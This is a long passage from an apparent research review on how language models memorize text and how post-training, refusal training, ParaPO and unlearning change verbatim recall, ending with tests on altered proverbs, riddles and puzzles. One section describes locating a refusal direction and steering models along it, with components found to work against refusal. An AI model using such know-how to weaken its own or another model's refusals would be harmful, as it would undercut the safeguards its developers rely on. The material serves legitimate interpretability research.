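Some researchers only look for patterns that accompany recall. Others alter a component of the model and check whether the output changes, which can show that the component contributes to recall.

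In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) collected 814 English idioms, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill", in which the earlier words leave only one plausible ending. At each layer of GPT-2 and BERT, two older models, they converted the internal state into word probabilities as if the model ended there. The last word of a memorized idiom rose to the top of the ranking in the lower layers, while its probability was still small. The upper layers then raised its probability to more than 0.6 on average. In ordinary Wikipedia text, the predicted word reached a final probability of about 0.2.

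They then switched off parts of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 medium, in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. This often changed the predicted word when done in the lowest layers, but rarely did in the upper layers, where it mainly made the model less confident. They ran this test only on memorized idioms, and damage to the lowest layers might disrupt almost any prediction, so the result doesn't show that those layers specialize in recall.

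In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) also found signs of recall in the lower layers, this time for longer passages. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small base model, and 442 passages whose last 50 tokens it recited exactly. They measured how strongly the model's error on each passage depended on each weight. For memorized passages, more of this dependence lay in the lower layers, and the pattern shifted smoothly as the number of correctly recited tokens rose. One attention head in a low layer stood out and attended mostly to rare words.

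These are correlations, but in a follow-up experiment, fine-tuning only the 0.1% of weights with the strongest dependence suppressed the passages at least as well as fine-tuning every weight. Fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not suppress them. The selected weights clearly affect recitation, but the passages may not be stored only there.

Stoehr and colleagues also replaced single words in the prompts with random ones. One replacement could change 45 of the 50 tokens that followed, but memorized continuations were on average harder to disrupt than non-memorized ones. It was easier to stop the model from reciting a passage than to make it write a particular alternative. This fits the earlier point that a refusal can take many forms, while an override may allow only one.

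Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, doubt that models keep memorized passages in a separate store. They continued pretraining matched pairs of Pythia models, adding certain passages to the training text of only one model in each pair. Then they prompted that model with the beginning of a memorized passage and replaced parts of its internal state with states from unrelated text. Only some of the memorized tokens changed. The share that depended on the beginning fell as the passage went on, and many tokens depended instead on nearby grammar, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one.

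The model that was not trained on the passages still correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens. When Huang and colleagues copied internal states from the other model into it, it could produce one or two more memorized tokens but almost never four in a row.

Recitation is therefore partly ordinary prediction, which helps explain why researchers have struggled to remove memorized passages without harming the model. This may also explain why post-training has weak control once the model is partway through a passage. If later tokens depend mainly on the words just recited, training that changes how the model reacts to a request may barely affect those tokens.

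Researchers disagree about which layers matter most. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts evidence for the lower layers with a 2025 study by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, who reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers while preserving the model's performance. *Guess or Recall?* proposes that the answer depends on the form of memorization. A simpler explanation may also reconcile the results. A model could identify the right word in its lower layers but still need the upper ones to select it, and a single wrong word prevents an exact match.

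### How post-trained models represent refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. It compared SFT, SFT with written reasoning, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. On one set of harmful prompts, some of them disguised, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses 34.3% of the time after SFT, 6.7% after SFT with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO.

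To look for the internal basis of refusal, researchers compared the models' average internal states on 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages, called a refusal direction, varied with the training method, even among models that started from the same base. The directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. This evidence is correlational, and the direction may partly reflect how harmful a prompt is rather than whether the model will refuse it.

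To get causal evidence, Nguyen and colleagues copied internal states between runs on harmful and harmless prompts and measured the effect on refusal. The largest effects were in late layers in all three models, but the components that mattered varied with the model and the training method. In Llama, a single attention head worked strongly against refusal after SFT, one late feed-forward block dominated after SFT with reasoning, and the effect was more spread out after ORPO.

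Adding the refusal direction to the internal state while the model was running, a technique called steering, worked better in the layers where harmful and harmless prompts differed most than in the late layers where copying had the largest effect. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, steering reduced unsafe responses by 18.8 percentage points in the first set of layers and by 5.8 in the late layers. In Llama after SFT, steering also reduced accuracy on a knowledge test from 35.5% to zero, so the direction affects more than refusal.

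Some of the differences between methods may come from the data, because ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other two used 20,000. The measurements are also noisy. Between two runs of the same Gemma model under matched conditions, responses to 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

### Recall and refusal in the same model

Even if models recall text in their lower layers and refuse in their upper ones, the evidence does not yet show that refusal overrides recall. Haviv et al. and Stoehr et al. studied small, older models without refusal training, while Nguyen et al. studied larger models but did not test memorized text. The refusal research also examined how a model processes a request, whereas the recall research examined how it continues a familiar text.

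None of these studies measured recall and refusal competing in one model. A direct test could use a post-trained model and passages graded by how strongly its base model memorized them. Researchers would start the model reciting each passage, then steer it towards refusal with increasing strength until it stopped. If strongly memorized passages required stronger steering than weakly memorized ones of the same length and subject, that would be causal evidence that memorization makes refusal harder to induce. The test would also need new text that the model predicts just as confidently, such as a long numbered list, to separate the effect of memorization from that of predictability.

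## Experiments that follow memorized passages through post-training

Ordinary post-training makes a model recite less memorized text, but much of what it stops reciting is still in the weights. Training aimed at memorized passages cuts recitation much further. In one experiment, the passages that started with the highest probability lost the most probability, which is the opposite of what we would expect if control were weaker for more strongly memorized text.

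Few researchers have followed the same text through both pretraining and post-training. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* found limited research on how memorization carries through reinforcement learning. It lists as an open question whether properties of the data predict which memorized text survives.

### Planted code under RLHF

Researchers can be sure of what a model has memorized if they add the text to its training data themselves. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini Ultra write 6,554 Python programs that use a nonexistent cryptography library, so the programs could not have been in any model's pretraining data. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion weights, on these programs and public code, and then applied RLHF.

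The researchers tested two kinds of planted text. They inserted one of 100 invented file paths that looked private, such as "/tmp/secure/OdessaReese", into each of 1,489 programs, so each path occurred in about 15 of them. In roughly 3,500 other programs, the model had to reproduce a randomly chosen line of code.

Because code is repetitive, a competent model can often guess the next line without having memorized it. Pappu and colleagues therefore used a control model fine-tuned on public code but not on the planted programs. They counted a line as memorized only if the tested model's output was within a 10% edit distance of it and the control model's was not. They also excluded targets shorter than ten tokens and targets that the prompt mostly revealed.

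The reinforcement learning stage used other code, and its reward model was not trained on the planted programs. The reward model was trained to score the real continuation of a file above code from a different file, so it did not discourage reciting. The researchers ran this stage three times with different KL penalties, set by a coefficient α that plays the same role as β in the earlier formulas.

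| Model | Planted file paths recited | Single-line coding score | Multi-line coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.8% | 0.507 | 0.260 |
| After, α = 0.5 | 54.8% | 0.519 | 0.263 |
| After, α = 0.1 | 46.8% | 0.431 | 0.262 |
| After, α = 0.005 | 12.6% | 0.217 | 0.206 |

As the penalty weakened, the model recited fewer file paths, but its coding scores fell too. At α = 0.1, recitation and the single-line score both dropped by about 15%. At α = 0.005, recitation dropped by 77% and the single-line score by 57%. Some of the drop in recitation is therefore probably because the model got worse at completing code in general.

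The fine-tuned model had memorized 319 lines of code, and between 43% and 47% of them stayed memorized after reinforcement learning, whatever the value of α. The paper's abstract states that examples memorized in fine-tuning remain so "in the majority of cases". That is wrong for these lines, but it fits the file paths better, at least under the two stronger penalties.

Oddly, α = 0.5 left the file-path rate unchanged but disrupted more than half of the memorized lines. The counting method may explain part of the difference. Pappu and colleagues chose the 319 lines because the fine-tuned model had passed the test on them, so the count could include lines that later failed but not lines that the model newly began to recite. The file-path rate covers all the relevant programs, so gains and losses can cancel out.

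Repetition may also partly explain why the file paths persisted more than the lines of code under a strong penalty. Fine-tuning made 18 passes over the data, which included each file path about 270 times and each line of code about 18 times in total. Under the weakest penalty the order reversed, because the file paths fell to less than a quarter of their earlier rate while the lines of code did not. The experiment measured memorization only as pass or fail, so it can't settle which pattern is typical.

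Planted text may also differ from text learned in pretraining. *PULSE* (2025), which tests unlearning in models that handle images and text, warns that knowledge from the two stages may differ greatly in how hard it is to remove.

### Text that post-training adds

Post-training can also make a model memorize new text. When Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned a model directly on the planted programs, it memorized 17.6% of the code lines. When only the reward model saw those lines, the final model memorized 0.9%. A reward model passes on only a score, so little of the wording reaches the final model. Preference training without a reward model exposes the final model to the text directly. With IPO, one such method and a close relative of DPO, two Gemma models memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of the lines.

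Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, looked for the same effect in models that other developers had already released. They prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn, generated a million samples, and searched the model's SFT data for the closest match to each. They compared texts with an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Many samples were nearly identical to real training examples. Matching by characters would have missed at least nine in ten of these, because small differences, such as changed answer options in a mathematics question, lowered the match score below the usual threshold.

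This is a looser standard than word-for-word recitation. A model that has learned a common type of exam question can write one that closely resembles a training example without having memorized that example, and Barbero and colleagues had no control model to rule this out. But they also found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, repeated some of its training questions word for word. The probability of some questions rose from 10^-11 to 10^-5 during training. Reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for writing the question, and Barbero and colleagues have no explanation for the rise.

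OLMo 2 was much more likely to reproduce an SFT example if similar text had also occurred earlier in training. Refusals are SFT examples too, and the chat models that Qi and colleagues tested began nearly all of their refusals with the same few words. A stock refusal is therefore probably a memorized continuation itself, and it may be misleading to think of refusal as a separate rule that acts on memorized text. The model has probably seen the refusal far less often than a famous passage, but the prompt format strongly favours it.

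### How much pretrained knowledge survives

Post-training doesn't seem to erase large amounts of what a model has learned, so a drop in recitation needs further explanation. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly 30 pairs of models, one from before and one from after a stage of training, on about 100 sets of questions. It counted the questions that a model answered correctly before and wrongly afterwards, because an average score would hide these losses if the model gained elsewhere. It then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. For example, if accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, luck accounts for switches from right to wrong on about 2% of the questions by its formula.

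Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models forgot less. Training a base model on written reasoning produced a similar pattern of forgetting, along with large gains in mathematics and logic. Harmon and colleagues add that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has lost the fact, which may only have become harder to elicit. For instance, one model specialized for code answered a plain question and then went on to write code, which made its answer hard to find.

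These results make wholesale erasure unlikely, but they don't measure recitation. The questions were multiple choice, and a model can still identify who gave a speech after losing its exact wording.

### Web snippets and books after general post-training

*ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) mainly presents a new training method, but it also compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after general post-training. The post-trained version, Tulu 3 8B, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, none of which was designed to stop recitation.

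They used four scores:

- Web: the model gets 64 tokens of a web page and has to continue it for 32. The score is the percentage of snippets for which the output overlaps with the original by more than half, measured by the longest sequence of words the two share in order.
- Books: the same, with 200 tokens of a book and a continuation of 50.
- Creative writing: the percentage of 11-word sequences in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile.
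- Quotation: how often the model correctly gives the opening of a public-domain book or poem when asked for it by title.

General post-training reduced the web score from 33.4 to 19.9 and the book score from 16.0 to 1.2. SFT alone accounted for most of both drops, bringing the scores to 22.1 and 1.8. The creative writing score fell from 17.3 to 8.7, mostly after SFT. The quotation score rose slightly, from 26.5 to 28.0.

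The last figure matters most for interpreting the others. After post-training, the model almost never continued a book from an excerpt, but it could still recite the openings of books when a user asked. This makes it unlikely that post-training erased the model's memory of books in general, though the two tests use different collections of texts, so they don't prove that the same passages stayed memorized.

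Prompt length alone is a poor explanation for why the book score fell by 93% and the web score by only 40%. Carlini and colleagues found that longer prompts bring out more memorized text, so the 200-token book prompts should have helped the model keep reciting. A chat model may treat a long excerpt as something to comment on and a short one as something to finish, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. The longer continuation also gave the model more chances to drift from the book.

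The explanation based on the choice of snippets has better support. The web snippets come from a public challenge in extracting training data, so they may be unusually easy to recite. Qwen 2.5 7B, another base model, scored 35.3 on the web snippets, slightly above Llama, but only 1.8 on the books. A model that has memorized hardly any of the books can therefore do well on the web test, which suggests that many of the snippets are widely copied or predictable. There is little reason for post-training to change how a model completes text of that kind.

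Memorization strength could produce the same gap. If most of the recited book passages were barely above the threshold for a match and most of the web snippets were far above it, a modest and equal change in the model would push most of the book passages below the threshold and leave most of the web snippets above it. That would support the idea that control is weaker over strongly memorized text. But Chen and colleagues report only the average for each collection. To separate the explanations, they would have to pair web and book passages that had the same probability under the base model, and use prompts of the same length.

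### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

ParaPO (paraphrase preference optimization) uses DPO to lower the probability of memorized text in general, without targeting particular works.

Chen and colleagues first had the target model continue a million web documents from their first 64 tokens, and kept the 16,000 segments (the top 1.6%) whose next 32 tokens it reproduced most closely. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, then paraphrased each segment, and each paraphrase was paired as the preferred text with the original as the rejected text. Training used the DPO loss given earlier, with β at 0.1, which falls as the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original. The pairs contain no user requests or refusals, so the model learns about the text itself, not how to answer a question. With two passes over the 16,000 pairs and 64 pairs per update, training took about 500 updates.

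To test which parts of this method matter, the researchers trained one model on the paraphrases alone, with ordinary next-token prediction, and another with ParaPO on random segments instead of memorized ones. They also tried two unlearning methods, which lower the probability of a chosen set of texts. They applied these to the same collection of books that the book test drew from, which gave unlearning a large advantage on that test.

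| Llama 3.1 8B | Web | Books | Creative writing | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Unlearning the books (the better of two methods on books) | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary training on paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO on random segments | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO on memorized segments | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Unlearning stopped the model from reciting the books but had little effect elsewhere. ParaPO reduced the book score by 90%, even though it trained only on web text. This large drop required training pairs in which the model had memorized the rejected text. Showing the model good paraphrases was not enough, nor was applying the same loss to random text.

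ParaPO also nearly eliminated quotation that users asked for. After training, the model supplied the opening of a requested book or poem in only 1.5% of cases. Its mathematics score fell from 58.0 to 53.5 and its general knowledge score from 64.0 to 61.2. The effects on Qwen were milder, with quotation falling from 31.0 to 12.5 and mathematics improving slightly.

Chen and colleagues built a switchable version so that the model could still quote. During training, they put either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's message. For pairs marked "Yes", they reversed the preference, so the model learned to prefer the original text to the paraphrase. They applied this to Tulu 3 8B, using equal parts paraphrase pairs and ordinary preference data.

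| Tulu 3 8B | Web | Books | Creative writing | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Same model, with a prompt against copying | 16.0 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| ParaPO | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Switchable ParaPO, "Copying: No" | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Switchable ParaPO, "Copying: Yes" | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

With the switch at "Yes", the model quoted almost as well as before, but with it at "No", the same weights produced less than half as many quotations and web snippets. This is direct evidence of suppression, because changing one word in the prompt can't restore text that the weights no longer hold. The switch also worked better than prompting alone, since the untrained model responded only weakly to a request for original text, except on quotations.

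With the switch set to "No", the model's score fell from 78.2 to 71.9 on one test of instruction following and from 32.8 to 23.9 on another. A version trained only on paraphrase pairs recited almost nothing at "No", with a web score of 0.1, but its score on the second test fell to 5.2. A model that no longer writes useful answers will also recite less, so the 0.1 probably overstates how much control the training gained.

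ParaPO mainly shortened the copied passages. In stories by the SFT-only version of Tulu, the share of 11-word sequences that also appear in the Pile fell from 19.8% to 7.3%, while the share of five-word sequences stayed at about 98%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned to leave a memorized text after following it for a while. If so, ParaPO can interrupt a recitation partway through, which ordinary refusal training does badly. But nearly every five-word sequence in ordinary prose occurs somewhere in a collection as large as the Pile, so the five-word share could hardly have fallen whatever the model had learned. ParaPO also did not reduce the borrowing of characters from known books, which Chen and colleagues measured in stories at 5.9% before the training and 6.4% after it.

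### Why the likeliest passages lost the most

The most direct evidence on the title question comes from 10,000 web documents that Chen and colleagues kept out of training. They computed the probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to a snippet of each document before and after ParaPO. For most snippets, the probability hardly changed. The snippets that had been most probable beforehand fell further as a group than the rest, and many of them became clearly less probable.

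If post-training had less power over strongly memorized text, the probabilities of these snippets should have changed the least. The result also goes against the earlier prediction that DPO's push against near-certain tokens is very weak at first. Perhaps most of the snippets were well short of certainty, or perhaps the push built up over 500 updates, since it grows as soon as the probability starts to fall. Chen and colleagues propose that the model can internally distinguish memorized text from a paraphrase and learned to make memorized text less likely wherever it occurred.

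A more mundane explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of things picked for an extreme first measurement to look less extreme in a second. It usually comes from random error, which is absent here because a given model always assigns a given text the same probability. A similar effect can still occur, because a snippet's unusually high probability under one set of weights is partly due to quirks of those weights, and almost any further training will disturb them. Snippets with a probability close to one also have almost no room to rise, so any large change must be a fall.

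Chen and colleagues could have tested how much of the pattern comes from disturbing the weights by drawing the same graph for a model after 500 updates on random segments or ordinary preference pairs. ParaPO on random segments also disturbed the weights, but it left the book recitation score at 12.6, compared with 1.6 for ParaPO on memorized segments. Disturbance alone therefore doesn't explain the drop in recitation, though it may explain some of the change in probabilities.

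The choice of training pairs also limits the conclusion. Chen and colleagues picked the segments that the model recited best and trained it to avoid them, so it is unsurprising that recitation of similar text fell the most. Most post-training doesn't select examples this way. A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests includes few memorized passages or none, and the ParaPO results are not evidence that such training would also act most strongly on the text the model has memorized most strongly.

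The passage whose probability falls the most in training can still end up the most probable. Suppose a model gives each token of a 32-token passage a probability of 0.999, and training lowers the natural logarithm of each probability by 0.1. The chance of reciting the whole passage drops from 97% to about 4%. In a second passage of the same length, each token starts at 0.9 and training lowers the logarithm by only 0.02, so the chance of recitation drops from 3.4% to 1.8%. The first passage's log probability fell five times as much, yet the model is still about twice as likely to recite it.

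The ParaPO result is good evidence against one version of the hypothesis, in which the probabilities of strongly memorized passages are hard to change. It doesn't rule out another version, in which a model is still most likely to recite the passages it had memorized most strongly. The web and book averages can't show whether this second version is true, because they aren't broken down by the passages' starting probabilities.

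### Unlearning frequent facts

Unlearning research aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without the expense of retraining it from scratch. This is harder than getting the model to withhold the data. Several unlearning studies have varied how well the model knew the data.

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. One group of biographies appeared ten times as often as another, in varied wording, and the models were also trained to answer questions about people. The researchers then tried to make the models forget facts from one group or the other by training on questions about those facts.

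One method was gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to lower the probability of the right answer. In the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare facts. But when the researchers gave the model the beginning of a biographical sentence to complete, it retained about 20 percentage points more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones, a difference that the questions alone would not have revealed. The gap between performance on the questions and on sentence completion was wider in larger models.

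Refusal training gave a more extreme result. Krishnan and colleagues trained the models to reply "I don't know" to the chosen questions. Accuracy at completing the biographies stayed at or above 98% for both frequent and rare facts, so the models had learned a new reply to a question but lost almost none of the underlying knowledge. Because both groups stayed near the maximum, this experiment can't be used to tell whether frequency affects refusal training.

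They repeated the work on OLMo 7B, a model whose pretraining text is public, so they could count how often each fact occurred in it. For example, "Paris" occurs near "France" more than 18 million times, and "Oranjestad" near "Aruba" about 44,000 times. They compared groups of facts whose typical counts differed by a factor of at least 100. Here frequency also mattered for refusal training. After training to say "I don't know", OLMo lost rare capitals and rare general facts faster than frequent ones, both when it answered reworded questions and when it judged whether an answer was true. For facts about who wrote a book, the difference appeared only when it judged whether an answer was true.

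Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how refusal varies with the strength of a model's knowledge, and it supports the hypothesis. It has two weaknesses as evidence about memorized passages. The model had to withhold facts, which it can express in many ways, rather than a fixed string of words. Frequent facts are also connected to more of the training text, so a model that has lost the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" can still infer the answer from many other sentences, which isn't true of the wording of a licence or a song. However, Krishnan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bărbulescu and Triantafillou, who worked with memorized Pile text in GPT-Neo and found that word-for-word memorization also makes unlearning harder.

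### When memorized data is easier to unlearn

Results for image classifiers seem to agree. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) measured the memorization of a training image by how much training on it raised the probability that a model would label it correctly. They then used several methods to make models unlearn 3,000 images with low, medium or high scores. Most methods did worse the more memorized the images were.

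But "worse" in that study means further from the behavior of a model that Zhao and colleagues retrained without the images. A model retrained without an ordinary picture of a cat still recognizes the cat, so the original model already matches the target on images with low memorization scores and has nothing to unlearn. The retrained model fails on highly memorized images, so the unlearned model has to fail on them equally often. Unlearning could therefore reduce accuracy most on the highly memorized images. Two methods that assign the images new labels even did best on these images by the researchers' own measure. The results could be encouraging for someone who wanted only to stop the model from giving the memorized answer.

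*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) reports the same tendency more directly. In its experiments, adding random noise to the training images forced small networks to memorize more. During unlearning, errors on the images chosen for removal rose faster in networks that had memorized more noise. The paper attributes this to how much the training examples have in common. When a network learns an example through noise unique to that example, the other examples do not reinforce it, so a few updates are enough to make the network forget it.

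The disagreement with Krishnan and colleagues comes largely from what each study varied. They varied how often a fact was repeated, and a frequently repeated fact is supported by a great many training examples. The image studies varied how unusual an image was, and a highly memorized image is typically an outlier supported by almost no other examples. Both repetition and unusualness can lead to near-certain recitation in a language model. A famous speech that thousands of pages quote in part is memorized like the frequently repeated fact, while a long serial number copied many times without variation is closer to the outlier image.

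Removing the two may also affect the model differently. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), Baluta and colleagues found that unlearning data unlike the rest of the training set takes more gradient ascent but does less damage to the model's general ability, whereas unlearning typical data is faster but removes much of that ability. This only partly agrees with the image results, since the unusual data took longer to unlearn. Cheng (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, finds that items that resist unlearning depend on longer chains of model components that reach into the later layers, while easy ones depend on shorter chains that end earlier. Two passages with the same probability under the base model could therefore respond quite differently to the same post-training.

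## Tests that set an instruction against a familiar phrase, puzzle or fact

Models often give a familiar ending or answer even when the question rules it out. In the few tests that compared more and less familiar material, models tended to do this more often with the better-known material. The tests in this section show that familiar text can override an instruction, but they don't measure refusal. Most also lack a base model for comparison, so they seldom show how much control post-training added.

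### Proverbs with a new ending

Memo Trap, the source of the "heavy" and "fonder" example, came out of a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Each of its 936 items has an instruction, the start of a well-known phrase and two possible endings, one familiar and one that fits the instruction. Researchers compute the probability the model gives each ending, rather than having it write one. They mark the item correct if the ending that fits the instruction is more probable, so guessing would score 50%.

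In most model families in *Inverse Scaling*, accuracy fell steadily as the models got larger. The OPT and PaLM families improved slightly at the largest sizes, but both started above chance and ended below it.

RLHF did not solve the problem. GPT-4 and an early RLHF version of it both scored below chance, and GPT-4 scored lower than every GPT-3 model. The contest organizers received these two results privately and had no further details about either model. A related task, Resisting Correction, requires the model to repeat a sentence without fixing a mistake in it. Performance on this task declined more steeply with size in two families of fine-tuned models than in base models. However, the organizers gave Anthropic's RLHF models plain text instead of the chat format they were trained on, which may have affected their scores.

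The organizers also point out a flaw in the scoring. A model might begin with the familiar word and still follow the instruction later in the sentence, as in "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy". Adding a period after each ending would rule this out. The example they print already has a period, but they list adding one as an improvement, so some items presumably lack it.

Accuracy can fall with model size even if the instruction affects larger models just as much, because they may have learned the familiar ending more strongly. As in the earlier example of refusal training, whether a given rise in log-odds is enough depends on how strongly the text was learned. An instruction that raises the log-odds of "heavy" over "fonder" by 5 multiplies the odds by about 150, which is enough if "fonder" was 100 times as likely beforehand, but not if it was 1,000 times as likely.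 To tell whether the instruction's effect shrinks in larger models, researchers would have to score both endings with and without the instruction.

The trend with size is also less regular than it first looked. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested four sizes of PaLM, a family of base models from Google, with three kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of Memo Trap items each model got right.

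| Prompt | 1 billion weights | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| With one solved example | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| With the same example and its reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |

With the instruction alone, accuracy fell as models grew and then partly recovered, though the largest model still did worse than the smallest. Wei and colleagues suggest that the smallest models can neither recite the phrase nor follow the instruction, medium-sized models can recite the phrase, and the largest are starting to ignore it. They did not test this explanation.

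In the other two rows, one solved example more than doubled the 62-billion-weight model's score, and an example with written reasoning nearly tripled it. So the model could override the proverb, but the instruction alone didn't get it to. Scoring was stricter in the last row because the model had to write out the exact answer. Those scores therefore have no 50% baseline, which may be why the smallest model scored only 4.5%.

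None of these scores comes from a model newer than early 2023, so they are not evidence about how current models handle proverbs.

### When the right answer is unlikely text

In Memo Trap, a particular phrase competes with the instruction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, studied tasks where there may be no such phrase but the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. One task was decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. On reversing a list of words, it scored 97% and 53%.

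How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

These results fit the earlier formula, in which how much post-training has to change the model depends largely on how rare the desired response is. A simpler explanation also fits. A model that is unsure of a few letters can guess them from the rest of the sentence, which works well for likely sentences and badly for unlikely ones. In that case, the low score reflects poor decoding, not a tendency to ignore the instruction.

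McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for the first letter, though it wrote far more reasoning for the second-letter version. Reasoning reduced the effect of probability but didn't remove it, and accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

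### Altered riddles

An altered riddle looks almost the same as a famous one but has a different answer. For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick.

In one of the original puzzles, two fathers and two sons go fishing and catch three fish, which is enough for one each. This is possible because there are only three people, a grandfather, a father and a son, and the man in the middle is both a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so the two fathers and two sons can be four people with one fish each. The familiar answer no longer works, because three people with one fish each would leave one over.

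Fascendini and colleagues gave both versions to nine models, ten times each. On average, the models solved 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered riddles, while a hundred adults solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. In about nine in ten of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were still a trick.

The models could have produced this result without recalling particular riddles if they had learned a general rule that questions worded like riddles have clever answers. To test for recall, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They scored the continuation's overlap with the real text from 0 to 1, then compared the scores with the model's answers. The analysis allowed for some models being better overall and some riddles being harder.

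A model that recalled a riddle better was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. For each additional standard deviation of recall, the odds of a correct answer were multiplied by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.90) on the altered version. That would lower an even chance of solving an altered riddle to about 43%. A general rule about riddles would not produce this difference, because it would apply equally to obscure riddles.

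This test comes closest in this section to relating override to memorization strength as defined here, but the evidence is still indirect. The researchers measured recitation in post-trained models, not probability in base models, so a low score could mean either weak memorization or suppression. For example, GPT-5.4 at first refused to continue four of the riddles, but continued them when asked again.

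The differences between models were much larger than the effect of recall, as these five show:

| Model | Originals recited nearly word for word | Originals solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

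Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same number of riddles, but Gemini solved more than twice as many of the altered versions. A model can therefore memorize many riddles and still override the memorized answers most of the time. Differences in post-training might explain the gap, but Fascendini and colleagues had no base models to test this.

### Misreading, typing errors and lack of practice

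A model may give the familiar answer to an altered question for reasons other than strong memorization. The simplest is that the answer is still right. In another riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, his horse could still be named Sunday. Fascendini and colleagues accepted such answers in their main results, so these answers don't explain the gap. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), annotators reworded the final question of each riddle to allow only one reading, then tested it on models to look for loopholes.

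The choice of items can also exaggerate the problem. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), people edited famous puzzles to make them trivial and were told to check that large models still gave the original solution. Gemini, for example, gave the original answer, 10, to both versions of a puzzle about 100 lockers. A collection built this way is good evidence that the error occurs, but not of how common it is.

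A model may also assume that the user made a typing error, which is often a sensible guess when a question differs from a famous one by a single word. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested this with 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, most at elementary-school level. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Accuracy was on average 52 points lower on the altered problems. When Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and to follow the literal wording, the gap shrank only to 47 points, so assumed typing errors explain at most a small part of it.

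The two-cars problem also raises the possibility that a model has learned to calculate an answer regardless of the wording, because homework questions nearly always have one. Yan and colleagues included 32 text problems with no solution, and DeepSeek-R1 recognized fewer than 10% of them as unsolvable. A model can fail to follow the question in this way without having memorized the particular problem.

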